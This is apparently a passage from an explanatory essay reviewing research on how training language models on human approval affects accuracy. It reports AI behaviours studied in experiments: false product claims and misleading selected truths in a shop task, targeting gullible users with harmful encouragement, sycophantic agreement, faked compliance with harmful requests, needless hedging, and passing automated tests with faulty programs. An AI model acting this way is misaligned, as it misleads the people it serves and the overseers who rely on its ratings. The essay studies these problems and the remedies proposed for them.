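|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

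Only the last row consists entirely of false claims. When the assistant doesn't know, its claim is unsupported but may be true. Either way, the assistant's claims became much less reliable. If half the products have the feature and the assistant can see which ones do, a claim that a product has it would be right 88% of the time before training and 59% after. Yet evaluators gave the trained model's answers the top rating more than 80% of the time, a large increase.

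Liang and colleagues also tested whether training had confused the model or made it indifferent to what it knew. They asked it separately, in a multiple-choice format, how likely the claim was to be true, and treated that probability as its belief. If *r* is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims, then:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|

The index is near 0 for a model that reports its beliefs and for one that consistently states the opposite, because both models' claims depend on their beliefs. It is near 1 when claims and beliefs are unrelated. RLHF raised it by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly stopped reporting the truth, rather than lost track of it. Their conclusion depends on treating a multiple-choice probability as a belief, a reasonable but indirect measure.

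Some of the most harmful answers contained no false statements, so a fact-checker looking only for those would miss them. These answers used paltering, which means misleading people with selected truths, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became more common after training, and its association with bad purchases nearly doubled in strength.

These large effects came mostly from the shop. Paltering rose by 57.8% there, but by only 7.9% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios and 4.1% on political questions. Another language model identified the paltering, and its labels matched the majority of human judges 70–90% of the time, depending on the kind of bullshit. But the human judges hardly agreed with one another, so the smaller increases are uncertain.

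One remedy is to delay the rating until evaluators have seen what the assistant's advice led to. *RLHS* did this with simulated outcomes. Models trained on these ratings served people's interests significantly better than models trained on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. The method needs a reasonable simulation, which is much easier to produce for a purchase than for a career decision.

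### Learning which users to mislead

In another task by Williams and colleagues, simulated users discussed problems such as gambling, drinking or violence with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some users approved when the chatbot encouraged the behaviour. Williams and colleagues called these users "gameable", because harmful tactics could win their approval, and varied how common they were.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. To see why, suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of responsible advice and the other 2 approve only of encouragement. Responsible advice for everyone gets 98 approvals, and encouragement for everyone gets 2. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets all 100. A developer watching the average would see approval rise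 from 98% to 100% and probably consider it an improvement.

The chatbot could tell gameable users from the others because each conversation began with a description of the user. These descriptions made gameable users seem gullible or dependent on the therapist, and the others independent. However, Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on labelling anyone gullible. Any cue that reliably separates the groups could serve the same purpose.

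The chatbot behaved similarly in two other tasks where all the users were gameable. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks. When they asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety training into every round. It did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the safety training, scores on those tests often didn't change, and a model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original.

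Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. But with this filter, the assistant in the booking task stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk people out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before replying, it usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding reasons for what they already want to do. They also caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its answer.

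The experiment shows what models can learn from training if some users reward harmful advice, but it doesn't measure how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users gameable, and they call one of the tasks unrealistic. A similar experiment on real people would be expensive and, for a task about addiction or violence, hard to justify ethically.

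### Approval for flattering advice

Real people seem to prefer advice that takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

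Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, because the model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. A model can even flatter users by contradicting them, as when it disagrees with someone who thinks they did something wrong. Questions about whether someone acted wrongly have no answer key, and a forum's verdict is one community's moral judgment, so an endorsement that goes against it is not a factual error.

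Two experiments measured the effect on 1,604 people. In the first, participants read about a conflict and imagined themselves as the person asking for advice. In the second, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to endorse their actions or not to.

| Effect of sycophantic advice | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
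| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the advice | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore reward advice that made people less willing to apologize. The experiments did not include such training, and they measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

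The equal quality ratings are weak evidence against the idea that users are more biased than strangers. If a personal stake made flattery much more appealing, the difference should have been larger when people discussed their own conflicts. But the experiments differed in other ways, including the length of the exchange, and participants in the first had to imagine that the conflict was theirs. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is also about false beliefs, which neither experiment tested.

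### What Claude's users approved

The most extensive evidence from ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. They call this disempowerment potential because they usually couldn't tell whether any harm had followed.

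Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

Claude most often risked distorting a user's beliefs by validating what the user already thought. In some conversations, it answered elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". Outright fabrication was much less common. The distortions most often concerned what another person thought or felt, such as whether a partner was a narcissist. Validating such claims falls between flattery and factual error, because the claims are true or false but neither Claude nor the user can look up the answer.

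In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on these ratings would therefore risk rewarding responses that could disempower users, although the study did not train a model on them.

The higher ratings might have other causes. People who discuss their relationships may rate more generously than people debugging software, regardless of the answer. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That standard is lenient, because labeling a "moderate" case "mild" still counts as a match.

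Replacing users' ratings with a more carefully designed reward may not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the answer with more disempowerment potential.

Some users regretted following Claude's advice. They had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". They would have rated the messages very differently at that point than when they first received the drafts. Later ratings would be less likely to show the harm to people who had come to believe a conspiracy theory that Claude had validated, because most of them still believed it, including some who had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

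## When training on approval makes answers more accurate

InstructGPT, whose training set the pattern for RLHF, was more truthful than GPT-3, the model it was built from. Ouyang and colleagues report that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

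InstructGPT made these gains by learning only from contractors' examples and preferences, without an answer key, and it was more truthful even when the prompt didn't ask for truthfulness. This is the best reason to doubt that training on approval generally makes models less accurate. People recognize many falsehoods, and a model that learns what they reject will make fewer of those mistakes.

### What the early measurements show

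TruthfulQA scores truthfulness and informativeness separately because an answer can be truthful without being informative, or the reverse. *WebGPT* (2021), a study of a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, gives the example of "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but not informative. InstructGPT's gain held when answers had to be both.

The size of the gain is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues say in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvements "small but significant". Both can be true if GPT-3 rarely gave such answers. The smallest version of InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The test's makers had also chosen some of the questions because they fooled GPT-3, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. InstructGPT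 still did better on the remaining questions, but its lead was a couple of percentage points smaller.

The measured fall in invented information has a different weakness, since contractors could count only the inventions they noticed. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed most factual errors in assertive answers. If contractors had noticed 80% of GPT-3's inventions but only 40% of InstructGPT's, the true rates would have been about 51% and 52%. Such a steep drop in detection seems unlikely, since the contractors had the source text in front of them, but the figures can't rule out a smaller drop.

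Both comparisons were with the original GPT-3, so they also include any gain from imitating the contractors' answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar change. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before post-training, and much better after RLHF. For example, the trained model chose "yes" over the familiar proverb when asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so the model may have seen some of the answers.

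The same training barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions, from 73.7% to 74.0%, so it doesn't seem to have taught the model many new facts. A more likely explanation for the TruthfulQA result is that the model already had the information it needed, and training made it repeat popular sayings less often.

### Fewer errors can still be more convincing errors

All of these tests count errors, and none of them measures how many of the errors a reader would believe.

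Ouyang and colleagues give an example that shows why this matters. They asked both models why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 replied that eating socks gives you a taste of the awakened mind, whose flavour turns out to be that of smelly feet. InstructGPT wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and that others think it restores energy after a demanding activity. Both models accepted the false premise, but only InstructGPT's answer sounds like something a person might have looked up. (It did add that no hard scientific evidence supports these theories.)

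The researchers picked this question to show a weakness, so it can't show how often such answers occur. They suspect the model answered this way because too few training prompts had false premises, rather than because contractors preferred answers with invented experts.

InstructGPT also sometimes hedged when it should have answered plainly. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and they think this taught the reward model to favour hedging in general. A developer's instructions can evidently push the reward towards hedging, even though people may prefer confident answers when left to themselves.

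### A fall in truthfulness, mostly from imitation

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found that training on human comparisons made models less truthful. They trained four models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on the HH-RLHF dataset. Each model first imitated about 100,000 preferred answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model by standard RLHF and another by direct preference optimization (DPO). Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average.

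Most of the fall in accuracy happened while the models were imitating answers, before the reward had any influence, so the result is poor evidence that optimizing for a learned reward damages truthfulness. Human approval may still have contributed, because the models imitated answers people had preferred. But an earlier language model wrote those answers, and imitating its answers might have lowered accuracy whichever ones people had chosen. Training another copy on the rejected answers would help to separate these explanations.

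The 25% fall may also be smaller than it sounds. It is probably a relative fall, so a model that started at 32% would end at 24%. Guessing among four or five options would score 20–25%. Li and colleagues call the change slight in their chart's caption.

The test required models to repeat the correct option, which may be hard for small models. In one example from the paper, the model gave the number of the right option followed by the words of a wrong one. Before any training, the smallest model failed to repeat any of the options about 8% of the time. Li and colleagues report these failures only for the untrained models, so some of the change in accuracy could reflect a change in how well the models followed the format.

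Their results on agreement are more relevant to whether models learn to seem right. Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about groups of people. Agreement rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, and again most of the change came from imitation. They suspect sycophancy caused the increase. If they are right, a model can learn to agree by imitating answers people liked, without being optimized against a reward model.

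### Deliberate deception before and after preference training

A more recent comparison found no sign that preference training makes models more willing to deceive. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied how models respond to harmful requests. A model could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving an answer that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. The paper compared published versions of the same models after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO.

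| Model | Faked compliance before DPO | Faked compliance after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker 8B | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| MiroThinker 14B | 0% | 0% |
| MiroThinker 32B | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| Tülu 8B | 0% | 0% |
| Tülu 70B | 7.2% | 0% |
| Average | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The difference between the averages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). But five pairs of models are too few to detect any but a large, consistent effect, and these models changed in opposite directions. The comparison also covers only DPO, which can use preferences from AI graders as well as from people.

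Even a much larger study of this kind would not show whether models learn to make convincing mistakes. The test explicitly gave each model the option of deceiving someone who had asked for something harmful. A model that has learned to support its wrong answers with impressive statistics may never choose to deceive anyone, because it only has to produce the kind of answer that earned rewards.

### When being right is the easier way to win approval

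The mixed results make sense if we work out what a model gains from each kind of improvement. Let *c* be the share of its answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that judges approve, and *f* the false positive rate. Then:

approval = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

If correctness rises by 10 percentage points, approval rises by 10 × (*a* − *f*) points. If instead the false positive rate rises by 10 points, approval rises by 10 × (1 − *c*) points. The table gives examples where judges approve 90% of right answers.

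| Starting point | Gain in approval from 10 points more correctness | Gain in approval from a false positive rate 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Model right 30% of the time, judges approve 40% of wrong answers | +5 | +7 |
| Model right 80% of the time, judges approve 40% of wrong answers | +5 | +2 |
| Model right 30% of the time, judges approve 10% of wrong answers | +8 | +7 |

When a model is usually right, making its mistakes more convincing can raise its approval only slightly, because it makes so few of them. On hard tasks, most answers are wrong, and a more persuasive style can make all of them more likely to be approved. Better judges approve fewer wrong answers, so a model gains more approval by correcting its mistakes.

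The incentive to be right also weakens as wrong answers become more convincing. If the false positive rate rises from 40% to 70%, a 10-point increase in correctness raises approval by only 2 points instead of 5.

The table compares equal changes, but one may be easier to achieve than the other. GPT-4 could apparently improve on TruthfulQA using information it already had. In the reading experiment, accuracy rose only once researchers supplied the whole text. *WebGPT* also made accuracy easier to achieve, by letting the model look things up. Every version of WebGPT beat every version of GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, but that comparison can't separate the effect of human feedback from that of search. The grading also differed, with people scoring WebGPT's answers and an automatic metric scoring GPT-3's.

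Approval gives the wrong incentive on questions that a model can't answer. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, and judges approve 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A guess then wins approval 63% of the time, so training favors admitting ignorance only if judges approve of that more often than they approve of a guess.

*TruthRL* (2025) tested a reward with three levels, for correct answers, false answers and admissions of uncertainty. Such a reward needs an answer key to tell correct answers from false ones. If a correct answer earned 1, a false one −1 and an admission of uncertainty 0, the guess in the example would earn −0.8 on average and the admission would earn 0. The researchers trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four. Their method produced the highest overall accuracy and the fewest false answers among the methods they compared,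 including RLHF. It gave very few false answers even on questions that almost no method could answer, where the other methods gave many.

### Giving judges an AI-written critique

When there is no answer key, developers can try to lower the false positive rate by helping judges find mistakes. The white lines in the robot hand's simulation helped judges see mistakes. With text, another language model can point out possible faults.

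Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to critique summaries by imitating human examples. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including ordinary mistakes by models or people and flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead the reader. The misleading summaries make this a good test of whether help works on convincing errors.

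Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. Their own work was harder to criticize, but on most tasks they were still better than smaller models at criticizing themselves. That is encouraging, because assistance is useful over the long run only if models get better at exposing errors as fast as they get better at making them less obvious. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models have relevant knowledge they can't or don't express in a critique, so a judge who sees no criticism can't conclude that the model found nothing wrong.

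In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. That preference is weak evidence on its own, since a critic trained on approval might learn to sound perceptive. But the critics also caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code, which is stronger evidence.

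The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". The critics had trained on code, but most of these tasks didn't involve it. This is direct evidence that human ratings of a commercial product's training data included false positives, though we would need to know how many examples were checked to calculate a rate.

Critics can also report bugs that don't exist, and McAleese and colleagues warn that this could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose reviewers see 50 faulty programs and 50 sound ones. The table compares two hypothetical critics that find the same real bugs but raise different numbers of false alarms.

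| | Faulty programs approved | Sound programs approved | Difference in approval rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 40 |
| Critic with some false alarms | 10 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 50 |
| Critic with many false alarms | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 30 |

The last column shows *a* − *f*, the incentive to replace faulty code with sound code. Both critics sharply reduce the false positive rate, but the second makes that incentive weaker than it was without help. The two critics would look equally good if a study reported only the number of bugs caught.

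In the experiment by McAleese and colleagues, teams of people and critic models caught about as many bugs as the critic models did alone but invented fewer. People can apparently filter out some false alarms without discarding the real bugs.

Assistance may work less well on the cases where people most need it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) considers a system in which an AI model checks the facts it is confident about and people check the rest. On the remaining claims, the model was less accurate than human raters working alone, so its advice could make raters less accurate. The assertion experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, in which incomplete explanations raised programmers' confidence, is a reason to take that risk seriously. But the advice could also help even when it is wrong, because it comes with search results and verified quotations that raters can judge for themselves.

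An opponent in a debate can also help judges catch mistakes, but a critic needs less setup because it can comment on an existing answer. A developer would still need to know how training on the assisted judgments affects a new model. The model might learn to avoid the additional mistakes that judges catch with help, or to make ones that the critic misses. To measure this, a developer could train two copies of a model, one on assisted judgments and one on unassisted judgments, and have independent experts test both.

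### Waiting until the consequences are known

Judges can also get better information by waiting. *RLHS*, which simulated what happened after someone took an assistant's advice, also tested its models on 200 people. Each person needed a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and could learn about the options only by asking a chatbot. One chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the outcome. Participants rated the service, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the service again.

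The researchers scored each decision by its result. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable product's.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
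| Participants' rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average result of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, but people who used the first one did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Their ratings had no detectable relationship with their results (p = 0.47), while users of the second chatbot who got better results tended to give higher ratings.

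The experiment tests quite directly whether approval is more useful for training when raters are better informed. Training on better-informed ratings produced a model that served people better, and people recognized this once they knew the outcome. But a language model playing the customer provided the training ratings, so only the final test involved human judgment. The conversations also used prepared replies.

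The simulation that supplies the outcomes doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that in 10% of cases it wrongly reports that a product has the feature. These errors make the feedback less accurate, but the assistant can't make them more frequent by describing the product more attractively, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant said. An immediate rating, by contrast, depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can change that expectation with a false claim.

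Some evidence suggests that the benefit of later ratings extends beyond shopping. The models were trained only on the simulated shop, but they were also tested on a separate benchmark for false statements, where higher scores are better. The original model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the one trained on later ratings 0.50. Immediate ratings barely reduced truthfulness on this test, even though they made the chatbot's product advice much worse, so testing on the benchmark alone would have missed most of the harm.

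### Tests and AI graders in place of people

If human judges are the problem, developers could remove them from the reward. OpenAI was already doing this for some behaviour in 2023. During RLHF, GPT-4 received an additional reward from graders that were also versions of GPT-4. A grader's input was the answer, a rubric written by people, and sometimes the prompt. For a dangerous request, the grader might use the rubric to classify the answer as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, or an answer with forbidden content. OpenAI introduced the graders partly because its instructions to human labelers had left some cases unclear.

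Such a grader can apply one rule consistently to very many answers. It is less useful for a question that nobody can turn into a rule, such as whether a long argument is sound. People still write the rubric and decide whether the grader follows it.

Developers have since shifted more of this work to programs and AI models, though how much is unclear. Human approval was still in use in 2025. Meta's experiment with hearts kept rewards based on annotators' judgments in every version of its chatbot, and OpenAI's account of the withdrawn ChatGPT update described users' ratings as one reward among several. The experiments in which approval was the only reward may therefore exaggerate its influence on a current model's mathematics or code, where programs can check the results. They are more relevant to advice and long explanations.

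Replacing human judges also solves only part of the problem. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came from two automatic tests, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple checks. Kenton and colleagues used an AI judge, and reward still rose while accuracy fell. Automatic tests and AI judges don't make exactly the same mistakes as a hurried person, but both can accept work that doesn't meet the real goal.

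A model's score could depend heavily on whether cheating counts as success. METR tests how well AI systems complete long tasks. It reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model's time horizon were 10 hours with cheating counted as failure and 240 hours with cheating counted as success, the same work would produce two scores that differ by a factor of 24.

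If a developer trained a model on an automated score that didn't detect cheating, cheating would earn as much reward as real success. A program checks only what its author thought to include, but a person who reads work that passed by cheating may find it obviously wrong.
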